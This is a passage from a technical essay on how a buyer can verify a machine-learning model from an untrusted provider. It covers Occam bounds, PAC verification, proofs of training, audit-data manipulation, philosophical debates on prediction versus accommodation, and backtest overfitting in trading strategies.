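The two sides agree on the main question. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that the theorem gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, and they treat Occam algorithms as a practical way to organize a search when little is known about the answer. They cite Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". They consider the passages about Occam's razor in the 1987 paper "decorative prose".

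Sterkenburg thinks that learning theory can justify something weaker. In an earlier paper with the same main title (2023), he argues that the relevant kind of simplicity is a property of classes of hypotheses, because the length of a single hypothesis depends on the language it is written in. He measures the simplicity of a class by its VC dimension. The curves sin(ax) have only one adjustable number, a, but they can fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of points, so by this measure the class is as complex as possible. Someone who wants success on the training data to be informative about new data has to keep the class simple. This reason for preferring simple classes does not assume that the world is simple, but it also does not show that a given simple class contains a good hypothesis.

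His 2026 paper extends the argument to methods that trade accuracy on the training data for simplicity. Suppose a learner divides a large class into 100 nested classes of increasing VC dimension and penalizes hypotheses from the later ones. If the 25th class contains a good hypothesis, the error margin is about half what it would have been without the division. If the only good hypotheses are in the last class, the margin is slightly larger than without the division. The learner can also see which class the chosen hypothesis came from. If it came from a late class, which makes the guarantee weak, or if it fits the data badly, the learner can start again with a different division.

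Arthur can use the Occam bound without settling this dispute. The bound is sound for any code he fixes before S is drawn, whether or not the world is simple or the code captures what people mean by simplicity. But an honest Merlin can pass only if some good model is short in Arthur's code, which depends on the world. Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out that neural networks are strongly biased towards functions with short descriptions, and do no better than chance when averaged over all possible functions. They take the success of these networks as a sign that the data people care about are unusually simple, but leave open why.

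## What Arthur gains when one condition is dropped

The Occam bound holds under all four conditions of the setting, but Arthur can use it to certify only models far shorter than most good ones. To judge the rest, he needs something the setting rules out, such as fresh samples, more time, a view of the training, or data that Merlin has not read.

### A few fresh labelled samples

If Arthur only wants to know how accurate M is, he can apply Hoeffding's inequality to a fresh sample without Merlin's help. Judging whether that accuracy is good is harder when no model is very accurate. If M gets 15% of fresh cases wrong, that could be excellent or very poor, depending on what other models can achieve, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out. They therefore defined PAC verification, in which Arthur checks whether M is nearly as good as the best model in an agreed class.

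Write L(M) for M's error rate on D, and L(H) for the lowest error rate of any model in the class H. Arthur exchanges messages with Merlin, draws some fresh samples, and finally either adopts a model or rejects. For every distribution D, the protocol must meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if Merlin follows the protocol, then with probability at least 1 − δ Arthur adopts a model with L(M) ≤ L(H) + ε.
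- Soundness: whatever Merlin does, Arthur adopts a model worse than that with probability at most δ.

A weaker version allows an error rate of up to 2L(H) + ε. Arthur could learn a good model without Merlin from on the order of d/ε² samples, where d is the VC dimension of the class, so the protocol is only worth running if it requires fewer samples from him. He can estimate L(M) from few samples, but he needs Merlin's help with L(H), which depends on every model in the class.

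### A certificate that no model does much better

Suppose a hospital predicts that a patient will respond to a drug if the level of a blood marker is at or above a threshold. Merlin proposes a threshold that is wrong for 20% of patients, and claims that no other threshold does much better. To support this, he names two levels, a and b, with a no higher than b. He says that 10% of all patients are below a and respond, and that another 10% are at b or above and do not respond. A threshold below a is wrong about everyone in the second group, and a threshold at a or above is wrong about everyone in the first. If Merlin's two percentages are right, every threshold is wrong for at least 10% of patients, so his error rate is at most twice the lowest possible. Goldwasser and colleagues call the pair (a, b) a certificate of loss.

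For a single hospital, this saves nothing, because Arthur could find a good threshold himself with about as many samples. The saving comes with d hospitals that each need their own threshold:

1. Merlin learns the d thresholds. For each hospital he also finds a pair of levels and the share of all patients in each of its two groups.
2. He sends Arthur the thresholds, the pairs and the shares. The shares add up to a claimed minimum error rate ℓ, counting one group per hospital.
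3. Arthur estimates the error rate of the thresholds from fresh samples and rejects if it is clearly above 2ℓ.
4. The pairs divide all possible patients into 2d + 1 regions, two for each hospital and one for everybody else. Merlin has stated a probability for every region. Arthur sorts his fresh samples into the regions and tests whether they fit the stated probabilities.

The last step needs on the order of √d log d samples, because Arthur tests the stated probabilities as a whole instead of estimating each one. Learning the thresholds takes on the order of d samples. Without Merlin, Arthur would need on the order of d/log d samples even to find out how good the best thresholds are.

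These figures treat ε as fixed. The full bound on Arthur's samples grows with 1/ε⁶, while the number needed for learning grows with 1/ε². For ε = 10%, ignoring constant factors, the protocol needs fewer samples than learning only when d is above ten billion. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that the exponent could be lowered. Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, lowered it for a similar class, whose models return 1 on a union of d intervals and 0 elsewhere. Their protocol takes on the order of √d/ε^2.5 samples and compares M with the best model itself, without the factor of two. By the same rough calculation, it needs fewer samples than learning once d is above ten. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, reduced the number of samples for intervals to the order of √d/ε² and found a protocol for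 unions of multidimensional boxes.

### How much Merlin's help can save

Mutreja and Shafer also prove that, for any class of VC dimension d, Arthur needs at least on the order of √d/ε² fresh samples, however long he talks to Merlin.

To see why, suppose the class can label d inputs in every possible way, and D produces these inputs equally often. In one case, every label is a fair coin toss, so no model is right more than half the time. In the other, each input has one label that occurs with probability 1/2 + ε, so the best model is right with that probability. A dishonest Merlin in the second case can deliver a worthless model and behave exactly as an honest Merlin would in the first. Arthur therefore has to use his own samples to tell the two cases apart.

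He does not know which way each coin leans, so he learns nothing from one label per input and has to rely on inputs that come up more than once. Two labels for the same input agree with probability 1/2 in the first case and 1/2 + 2ε² in the second, so he needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ such pairs. A sample of size m contains about m²/(2d) pairs. Setting this equal to 1/ε⁴ gives m on the order of √d/ε². This is a rough version of Liam Paninski's 2008 result, on which Mutreja and Shafer base their proof.

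For d = 10,000 and ε = 5%, Arthur needs 40,000 samples with Merlin's help and 4 million without it, again ignoring constants. Measuring M's own accuracy to within five points would take about 400 samples. *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024) generalizes the argument. If a good model would let Arthur solve some distinguishing problem with few further samples, and Merlin cannot help with that problem, then verifying the model takes nearly as many samples as solving the problem without Merlin.

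For some classes, the saving almost disappears. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class with 2d² possible inputs, in which every model returns 1 for half the inputs and 0 for the rest. Suppose every correct label is 1, but some inputs are much more common than others. The best model is then the one whose zeros fall on the rarest inputs. To check that Merlin has found it, Arthur has to learn which inputs are rare, which takes on the order of d samples. Learning the class without Merlin takes about as many, apart from a logarithmic factor. But Arthur needs that many samples only if he insists on a model from the class. If he accepts any model, Merlin can send the one that always returns 1, and Arthur can confirm that it is accurate with a few fresh samples.

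### Other uses for a few samples

Sometimes Arthur needs the labels of particular inputs that only Merlin can measure. In another protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues, Arthur mixes inputs whose labels he already knows into his questions, and rejects if Merlin gets any of them wrong. For example, if Arthur asks 100 questions, already knows 20 of the answers, and Merlin lies about 10 of the 100, Arthur catches him about nine times in ten. The known inputs must come from Arthur's own fresh samples, because Merlin would recognise any taken from S and lie only about the others.

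A provider with many customers would rather publish one certificate than answer questions from each of them. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) shows how to do this for training methods, such as gradient descent, that run on answers to questions about averages over D, where each question may depend on earlier answers. Merlin publishes M and the answers to all k questions. Arthur runs the method himself on Merlin's answers to recover the questions, then checks every answer against his own fresh samples.

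Merlin fixed the answers before Arthur drew his samples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each answer, and the number of samples Arthur needs grows only with the logarithm of k, the number of answers. He needs about 740 samples to check one answer to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 3,500 to check a million at once. Training takes a number of samples that grows roughly with √k. If the answers pass, M is as good as a model that the method could have produced from Arthur's own distribution, even if Merlin's data came from somewhere else. Arthur still has to carry out the whole calculation, so he saves samples but not computing time.

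Fresh cases can also be easy to collect but hard to label, for example when a specialist has to read every scan. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, count cases and labels separately. Suppose Arthur wants to accept models with an accuracy of 90% and reject those below 88%, a gap g of 0.02. He draws on the order of 1/g² fresh cases, or 2,500, and asks Merlin to mark M's answer to each as right or wrong. He then re-marks a random selection himself. If Merlin's total is wrong by two percentage points, Merlin must have mismarked at least 2% of the cases, so 150 checks will catch him with 95% probability. The number of checks grows only with 1/g. The method tolerates honest disagreement between the two markers, as long as it averages less than half of g.

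Arthur still has to collect the 2,500 cases, and Merlin must not change M after Arthur starts. Couteau and colleagues prove that no amount of interaction reduces the number of cases below the order of 1/g², unless the accuracy is close to 0 or 100%. On the order of 1/g cases are enough if both sides have a program that generates cases from random seeds they can choose, but the result then describes the program's cases instead of real ones. The method does not help Arthur with company accounts, because he lacks new cases there.

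### Two competing providers

Arthur could also be a little less distrustful. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) gives him two providers, at least one of whom is honest, but he does not know which. He wants to pick the more accurate of two models.

In their simplest protocol, Arthur draws new unlabelled cases and sends them to both providers, who report the correct labels and the two models' answers. Where the reports agree, he can believe them because one provider is honest. If they disagree anywhere, he checks one disputed value himself and from then on relies on the provider who was right. He therefore measures at most one label, however many cases he uses. Their example is a choice between two models that predict how proteins interact, where checking a prediction often means making and purifying the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope.

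A more demanding protocol guarantees Arthur a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, even when both are almost always right. Arthur needs random inputs on which the two models disagree, and these may be a tiny fraction of all inputs. The providers help him find them by computing sums over all inputs, which he can check by repeated halving. One provider states a total for all inputs and for each half of them. The other points out a half whose stated total is false, if there is one. They divide that half again and continue until a single input remains, which Arthur checks himself. With 20-bit inputs, this takes 20 rounds, although there are over a million inputs.

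The stronger protocol requires that Arthur can get a label for any input he chooses and look up that input's probability under D. Canetti and colleagues prove that if he lacks either ability, he needs at least 1/η samples to be sure of choosing a model whose error rate is within η of the better one's. The providers may also need exponential computing time.

A buyer who can order laboratory tests might use such a protocol, provided the two providers do not collude. The protocol cannot help with next quarter's share returns, because no provider can report them yet.

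### Merlin commits and Arthur waits

If Arthur can postpone his decision, he can test M on new cases when they eventually arrive. Merlin has already handed over M, so Arthur only has to keep a dated copy. If Merlin instead wants to keep M secret until then, he can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short string that hides M but prevents him from later passing off a different model as the one he committed to.

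Suppose M predicts whether a company's shares will beat the market in the coming quarter, and guessing is right half the time. Merlin claims an accuracy of 60%. Arthur sets the pass mark at 55% and wants at most a 5% risk of error either way. Over n independent cases, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, and the pass mark should be 1.645 standard deviations from both 50% and 60%. This gives

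n = (1.645 × 0.5 / 0.05)² ≈ 270.

One company with quarterly results would take about 67 years to supply 270 cases. Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no use of the normal approximation, asks for 600 cases, or 150 years. The wait depends strongly on how good the model is supposed to be:

| Claimed accuracy | New cases needed | Years at four a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 1,080 | 270 |
| 60% | about 270 | 67 |
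| 70% | about 65 | 16 |
| 90% | 13 | 3¼ |

For the last row, Arthur accepts M if it gets at least 10 of the 13 cases right. A worthless model passes 4.6% of the time, and a model with 90% accuracy passes 96.6% of the time.

Arthur can shorten the wait by reviewing the evidence after every quarter and stopping as soon as it is strong enough to accept or reject the claim. With Abraham Wald's sequential test, he would need about 130 cases on average for the 60% claim, which would still take more than 30 years.

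He gains more by following many companies at once, though less than their number suggests. Suppose M's successes on any two companies in the same quarter have a correlation of ρ. Then N companies are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred companies count as about nine, and no number of companies counts as more than ten. Testing the 60% claim would then take about seven years, if different quarters are independent and D does not change in the meantime.

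Arthur also has to know about every model that Merlin committed to. If Merlin registers 20 worthless models under different names and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes a test with a 5% error rate. He can then present that model without mentioning the others.

### Rerunning the training

Suppose Merlin discloses his training program, including any random seeds. Arthur can set aside 12,000 of the 60,000 MNIST images at random, run the program on the other 48,000, and score the resulting model on the 12,000. This looks like an ordinary held-out test, and Merlin cannot know in advance which images Arthur will choose.

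The test fails if the program already contains S. Arthur withholds the 12,000 images when he runs the program, but Merlin had access to them when he wrote it. In the extreme case, the program ignores the images Arthur gives it and returns a lookup table of all 60,000, which would score 100% on any split. Merlin can also include information about S in less obvious ways, such as starting weights that he trained on all of S or a random seed that he chose from a million because it gave the best results.

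A short program cannot hold much of S, so Arthur can apply the reasoning behind the Occam bound to the training program instead of the model. For any program fixed in advance, the 12,000 images are a fair test of the model it produces from the others. If Arthur divides his 5% risk among all possible programs according to their length, then with 95% probability every program of k bits satisfies

error on new cases ≤ error on the held-out examples + √((k ln 2 + ln 20) / 2m),

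where m is the number of held-out examples. As before, the program has to run on an isolated machine, in a language that is older than S.

This can certify models that are far too long for the Occam bound. The nearest-neighbour method stores every training image, but its program fits into 100 characters, or 800 bits. With 12,000 held-out images, the added term is 15 percentage points. In Chatterjee's experiment, the method got 97% of new images right on the two-class digit task. If it does equally well on the held-out images, Arthur can be confident that its accuracy is at least about 82%. For a training program of 1,000 characters, however, the added term is 48 points, which is too large to be useful because guessing is right half the time.

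### What a proof of training establishes

Arthur may lack the computers to rerun a large training job, and many providers do not want to disclose their data. A zero-knowledge proof of training is meant for such cases. The provider publishes commitments to a dataset and a model and proves that a stated procedure produces the model from the dataset. *ZKBoost* (2026), which constructs such proofs for the decision-tree method XGBoost, sets out three requirements: an honest provider can produce a valid proof, anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that fit the procedure, and the proof reveals nothing about either beyond the commitments.

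According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a provider using the paper's scheme could not use examples outside the permitted data, skip or reorder updates, or change the training settings without invalidating the proof, except with negligible probability.

Such proofs take a lot of computation. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because it runs for a long time, it often involves randomness, and each step depends on the one before. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a scheme for large language models in which a valid proof convinces an auditor that an objective such as the loss has a stated value for hidden weights on public text. Arthur could compute such a value himself, since he has both M and S.

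All these proofs concern the relation between a model and a dataset, which may be skewed or invented if it is hidden. Here Merlin can commit to S itself, so Arthur knows the data are genuine. But the procedure may still contain S, as in the rerun. The proof also covers only one run. If Merlin trained a million models and kept the one that fitted S best, he can give a valid proof for that model without mentioning the others.

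Arthur could still use a proof of training to avoid rerunning Merlin's program. He would choose the split at random, Merlin would prove that the program produced a certain model from the 48,000 images, and Arthur would score that model on the other 12,000. The score would be exactly as strong as evidence as if Arthur had run the program himself, so its strength would again depend on the program's length.

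### Audit data that Merlin has not seen

A fair test can use existing examples, as long as Merlin did not know them when he built M. If Arthur had kept 1,000 examples out of the public dataset from the start, he could use them as he would use 1,000 fresh ones.

Many proposed certification schemes overlook this. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines schemes in which a company proves that a secret model meets some standard on an audit dataset. One example is an insurer that saves money by denying claims. A regulator might require at least 95% accuracy on the audit data to prevent unjustified denials. But if the insurer knows the audit data in advance, it can choose its training data so that an honestly trained model passes and still denies most claims.

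In one of their experiments, a model was more than 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on fresh samples from the same distribution. In the fairness experiments, models treated two groups almost identically on the audit data and almost as differently as possible on new cases. A proof of training would not expose any of these models, because the training follows the stated procedure exactly. The attacks on accuracy and fairness audits also worked when the provider knew only a small part of the audit data. Two standard statistical tests regularly failed to detect that the training data were unusual. The main experiments used decision trees, and the results for other kinds of model are preliminary.

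Luck and colleagues then reviewed nine published schemes and found six of them at least partly vulnerable. The cryptographic proofs in these schemes are valid for the audit data, but some of the schemes allow those data to be public or do not specify when the provider gets to see them.

They recommend that the provider commit to the model before the auditor draws the audit data, and only then prove how the model performs on them. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and accepts models with an error rate of up to t + δ on n audit examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a model that meets the standard fails is at most 2 exp(−2nδ²), and so is the probability that a model with a true error rate above t + 2δ passes. With 10,000 examples and δ = 2 points, both probabilities are below 0.1%. An auditor who wants an error rate of at most 10% would then accept up to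 12% on the audit data, and a model with a true rate above 14% would be very unlikely to pass. Halving δ to one point at the same risk takes 40,000 examples.

In these schemes, the provider sees the audit data during the proof, so the auditor needs new data next time. Arthur, by contrast, holds M and can score it in private. If he only ever tells Merlin "pass" or "fail", he can use the same examples for several attempts. After a series of failures, Merlin knows only that each attempt failed, so Arthur could in principle have written down in advance which model Merlin would submit next. Dividing the 5% risk among 100 attempts raises the margin for 1,000 private examples from 3.9 percentage points to 6.2. This calculation would no longer hold if Arthur also told Merlin the scores, as the organisers of machine-learning competitions do.

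## How much a good fit to known data is worth: the argument and the record

Private audit data are good evidence about M because Merlin could not have built M to fit them. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about how much this matters. In their terms, a theory accommodates an observation if its maker used it to construct the theory, and predicts the observation otherwise. Predictivists hold that predicted data support a theory more than accommodated data do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar".

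Mill's side argues that the same M fits the same S equally well whether Merlin read S before or after he built M. If support depends only on how a theory relates to the data, the order of events cannot change it.

### A hundred coin tosses

The best-known reply is Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988). In its example, one person watches 99 tosses of an ordinary-looking coin, reads back the results, and predicts heads on the 100th toss. Another person writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out as written. The hypothesis and the evidence for it are the same in both cases, but people Maher asked put the chance of heads on the last toss at about one half in the first case and close to certainty in the second.

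Maher's explanation is that the tosses are also evidence about the method that produced the list. Suppose the odds that somebody has a reliable way to foresee coin tosses are one to a billion. A guesser gets 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so the odds that a predictor who does so has a reliable method are about 6 × 10²⁰ to one. The person who read back the results would have got them right with or without such a method, so the odds for that person stay at one to a billion, and their forecast for the last toss is almost certainly a guess.

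Prediction has this advantage only when we are unsure how reliable the forecaster's method is. If we already know that a forecaster is perfectly reliable, or is only guessing, it normally makes no difference whether the forecast came before or after the 99 tosses. Maher also describes odd cases in which prediction counts against a hypothesis. For example, an experimenter might toss the coin 100 times in secret and show people the first 99 results only if the last toss was heads, so that being shown the results is evidence that the last toss was heads.

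The number of people who tried also matters. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, cite Eric Barnes's point that in a large enough community of forecasters who toss coins, a successful predictor looks like a lottery winner. Merlin's million worthless rules for 20 quarters of share prices were like those forecasters.

Maher uses the periodic table as a historical example. In 1871, Dmitri Mendeleev published a table of 62 elements and described three undiscovered ones that would fill gaps in it. Maher argues that chemists became much more confident about the third after others found the first two, although the evidence had grown only from 62 elements to 64. Historians disagree about this case, and Douglas and Magnus think it remains unclear whether the predictions persuaded chemists more than the table's fit to known facts did.

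Marc Lange's version of the coin example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is closer to Arthur's problem. The 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, and both people forecast tails for the 100th. It then hardly matters which of them had seen the results before forecasting. Lange concludes that the original list seemed untrustworthy because it looked like an arbitrary conjunction, a statement whose parts lend each other no support, such as "The sun contains helium and 17 is a prime number." A successful prediction suggests that something connects the items on the list, but this adds little when the pattern is already visible.

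Merlin's lookup table is a list of 60,000 unconnected statements, so checking that it has the right label for one image gives Arthur no reason to trust it on another.

### Penny, Annie and the risk of overfitting

In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when nothing in it guards against overfitting. They imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor bases her theory on part of the data and predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator sees all the data first and then builds a theory that fits.

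To compare the two theories, Hitchcock and Sober use the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which estimates how well a type of model will predict new data:

AIC score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose Annie's curve has 12 parameters and a log-probability of −40, while Penny's has 3 and fits slightly worse, at −45. Annie's score is −52 and Penny's is −48, so we should expect Penny's curve to predict better. We did not need to know who had seen what. Hitchcock and Sober conclude that if both scientists propose the same theory, or if we can calculate and compare their scores, the history adds nothing. It can matter when we don't know which theories they proposed or how they arrived at them. Penny's success is then evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

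They also give an example in which accommodation is harmless. Marsha measures her desk, reads 150 centimetres on the tape, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She built this hypothesis to fit her only observation, but the observation supports it very well. Deborah Mayo makes the same point about a class's average test score. An average calculated from the students' scores is bound to fit them, but a wrong figure would not have fitted. These examples refute the extreme view that data never support a theory built to fit them. The Occam bound, which certifies a short program whose author has read all of S, is another counterexample.

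Roger White compares the theorist to an archer. A theory may fit the data because the theorist designed it to fit, or because the theorist's way of choosing theories is well aimed at the truth. If we know it was designed to fit, the fit is no evidence of good aim. White thinks that prediction keeps some of its advantage even for a judge who knows everything the scientific community knows, because even experts cannot be sure how reliable their own methods and instruments are. Most other defenders of prediction make the weaker claim that it is a sign of something else that matters, such as a reliable method or a theory that has not been overfitted.

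### The view that only theory and data matter

John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have other reasons for it, and that these reasons make it more credible. If the theory was only a lucky guess, in his view, proposing it before seeing the data adds nothing to its credibility.

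Colin Howson turned this into a calculation. Suppose two frameworks each have a 10% chance of being right. One implies the observed result outright. The other has an adjustable number with 20 equally likely values, only one of which gives that result. The second framework with that value starts with a probability of only 0.5%, because the framework and the value both have to be right. Both hypotheses imply the result, so observing it leaves the ratio of their probabilities at 20 to 1, and the predicting theory's lead comes entirely from its higher starting probability.

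John Worrall reaches a similar conclusion by asking what the data were needed for. For example, one can calculate the wavelength of a sodium lamp's light from its pattern of light and dark bands, but the pattern supports that wavelength only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* applies this view to Maher's example and argues that Maher's account does not show that the order of theory and evidence matters in any scientifically significant way.

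In machine learning, S corresponds to the light pattern and the weights correspond to the wavelength. A network's fit to S is evidence for its weights only if there is already reason to think that this kind of network, trained in this way, suits the problem. Arthur might have such a reason with an ordinary provider, but he has none with Merlin.

### Does seeing the theory make prediction unnecessary?

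If Hitchcock and Sober are right, prediction should matter most to a judge who cannot inspect the theory. Arthur cannot inspect the model when he has only black-box access, and their claim holds very strongly for him. A lookup table can fit S just as well as a good model, so a good fit does not change Arthur's opinion of Merlin, but fresh examples can settle whether the model is good.

White-box access makes prediction unnecessary for only some models. Douglas and Magnus point out that AIC rests on assumptions that can't be checked using AIC. It also requires someone to decide what counts as an adjustable parameter. A complicated polynomial can pass as a model with one parameter if its author writes in all the other coefficients as fixed numbers. Likewise, Merlin could present a network with 335,114 weights as having only one adjustable weight, which would reduce its penalty from 335,114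 to 1. Douglas and Magnus say there is no formal rule for when this is legitimate. Description length avoids this problem because constants take up bits too, but by that measure most good networks are far too long to certify.

A judge can also understand a hypothesis completely and still be misled about its support. Mayo discusses a study, described by Leslie Kish in 1959, that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many pairs, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. A judge told only that early weaning goes with nail biting could not tell how many other pairs the researchers had examined. If there were 10,000 pairs, naming one would take at least 13 bits, and the Occam bound would correct for the search by counting those bits. AIC would apply the same penalty to this pair as to one that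 a researcher had chosen beforehand.

The spoofing theorems showed that even the complete code may not be enough for a judge to work out how likely a model is to have been overfitted. For the purposes of Hitchcock and Sober's argument, an Arthur who holds an obfuscated program hasn't inspected the theory at all. Their claim therefore seems right, provided the judge can assess the likelihood of overfitting.

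### When the maker may be lying

Hitchcock and Sober's Annie is prone to error, but she is trying to find a good theory. Suppose Arthur thinks that a good model would fit S with probability 95%, and that a bad model from an honest but careless Merlin would fit it with probability 30%. A good fit then roughly triples the odds that the model is good. If Merlin is dishonest, he makes sure that a bad model fits, which raises the 30% to 100%, and a good fit slightly lowers the odds. Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. The fit to S is not a severe test of a dishonest Merlin's model, because he can make sure that a bad model passes.

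Dishonesty also limits what Arthur can count as a prediction. Philosophers now mostly accept that a theory can predict facts that were already known, as long as its maker did not use them to build it. Astronomers knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit long before Albert Einstein explained it, but many people count it as a prediction of general relativity because he seems not to have used it in building the theory. Arthur can't apply this standard to Merlin, because he would have to take Merlin's word for which parts of S went into the model. He has to use the older standard, which counts data as predicted only if the maker did not have them.

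Even that standard can be abused. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence in her laboratory, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then publicly predicts the same evidence. They consider such deceptions rare. A buyer who suspects one should test M on outcomes that did not yet exist when Merlin delivered it, or that Merlin had no way to obtain.

White's archer analogy needs a further qualification, because a skilled archer can choose to miss. If Merlin sends Arthur one forecast at a time, a long run of successes shows that he can forecast well, but not that he will keep doing so once Arthur has staked more money on the next forecast. A delivered model is safer in this respect, because Merlin can no longer change it.

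The risk of faked data is one reason to favour accommodation over prediction. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that a scientist who has already announced a theory has a motive to fake data that confirm it. A scientist who collects the data first has no theory to protect and can fit one to whatever they find. In one of Dellsén's examples, Andrew Wakefield claimed that 8 of 12 children had shown symptoms of autism within days of a vaccination, when only one had.

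Dellsén measures the effect with a rule for uncertain evidence, which averages the theory's probability if the data are accurate and if they are not, weighted by how sure we are of the data. Suppose a theory is 80% likely if the data are accurate and 20% likely otherwise. If we are 99% sure of the data, the theory is 79.4% likely, and if we are 90% sure, it is 74% likely. This advantage does not help Merlin, since Arthur has his own copy of S and would trust it equally whether Merlin had predicted it or accommodated it. But the drug company that ran its own study and released a model along with the results controlled both the data and the model, so its customers have to worry about both.

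### Trading strategies

Finance has the longest record of models fitted to public data and then compared with new data that arrived slowly. A bank selling a trading strategy usually shows a backtest, a calculation of what the strategy would have earned in the past. The standard summary is the Sharpe ratio, which is the strategy's average yearly return minus that of a safe investment, divided by the yearly volatility.

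According to *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), anyone can easily get a high backtest by trying a fairly small number of versions of a strategy, and analysts rarely report how many they tried. A rough calculation shows how few it takes. For a worthless strategy, the Sharpe ratio measured over y years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. If a bank tries several independent worthless strategies and keeps the best, that one will on average show the following ratio:

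| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio over 5 years | Best Sharpe ratio over 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) opens with an imaginary sales pitch citing five years of daily returns and a Sharpe ratio above 1. The best of fifty strategies with no real predictive skill would be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of roughly 1 over the same period.

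Two studies have compared how trading strategies performed in backtests with how they performed afterwards. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 algorithms that users had written on Quantopian, a website for developing trading strategies. The algorithms' backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in their later Sharpe ratio. The gap between the two tended to be larger for users who had run more backtests. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016) examined 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and promoted. The median fall in the Sharpe ratio from backtest to live trading was 73%.

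Liu's sample is the closest to Arthur's situation, because it consists of products that institutions marketed on the strength of backtests. It covers 1,726 strategies from ten institutions between 2009 and 2025. On average, the backtest covers 13.7 years and the live record 5.6. Liu compared returns shortly before and after each launch, scaling every strategy to a volatility of 10% a year. Yearly returns were 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points lower after launch, a larger fall than ordinary regression to the mean would produce. The true gap is probably wider, since the data leave out trading costs and strategies that the institutions never launched. (Liu works for an asset manager, which supplied the data.)

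Liu attributes the fall in returns mainly to when strategies were launched, not to overfitting. Institutions launched them during a good period for all strategies of their kind, such as those that buy shares whose prices have been rising, and most of the apparent skill came from that period. When he compared each strategy with the average of the others of its kind, the backtest hardly predicted later performance. The fall in returns differed by more than four points between strategies launched after their group's weakest periods and those launched after its strongest.

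This matters for every bound that treats S as thousands of independent draws from D. Fourteen years of daily returns contain about 3,500 numbers, but they may cover only a few different market conditions. Even without overfitting, Merlin could deliver a strategy that works only in the conditions S contains.

### Published predictors and blind searches

Academic research offers a comparison, since most of the researchers had no product to sell. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) collected 97 characteristics that 80 peer-reviewed studies had linked to later share returns. For each one, they simulated buying the fifth of shares expected to do best and betting against the fifth expected to do worst. They then compared the returns during the years covered by the original study, between the end of its data and publication (about 56 months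 on average), and after publication.

In the original samples, the portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month. McLean and Pontiff estimate that returns were 26% lower after the sample ended and 58% lower after publication. They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of statistical bias, including chance patterns mistaken for real ones, because some investors had probably traded on the findings before publication. They attribute the further fall to investors who read the published studies. A model can therefore change D, because a pattern in share prices weakens once enough people trade on it.

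A 26% loss is small compared with what a lookup table would lose. Perhaps the researchers' economic reasoning limited the loss, as Keynes would have expected. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) tested this in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* They generated 29,315 ratios from 242 items of company data without regard to economic sense, and kept those whose link to returns was statistically significant (a t-statistic above 2) over the same years as a published study. They scaled every predictor to earn 1% a month in those years.

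Afterwards, the published predictors kept 53% of their returns and the mined ones kept 51%, a difference in return of 0.02 percentage points a month. Predictors that their discoverers had explained as a reward for risk did, if anything, worse than the mined ones. The search also found themes that academics published only decades later. Chen and colleagues note that their comparison covers research published between 1973 and 2016, and that methods have changed since.

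These results count against the idea that accommodated data are worthless. If none of the 29,315 ratios had been related to returns, about 1,300 would have passed the threshold by chance, and they would have earned nothing afterwards. The ratios that did pass kept half their returns, so many must have been related to returns. A buyer who knew only that a predictor came from such a search could reasonably expect about half the advertised return.

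But this 50% is an average over everything that passed the threshold, so Arthur can rely on it only if the seller picks honestly from the results of a search. Merlin can instead write a program that stores every company's past returns and trades on them. Its backtest will be far better than that of any of the ratios, but the program will have no value afterwards.

### A vendor's clinical model

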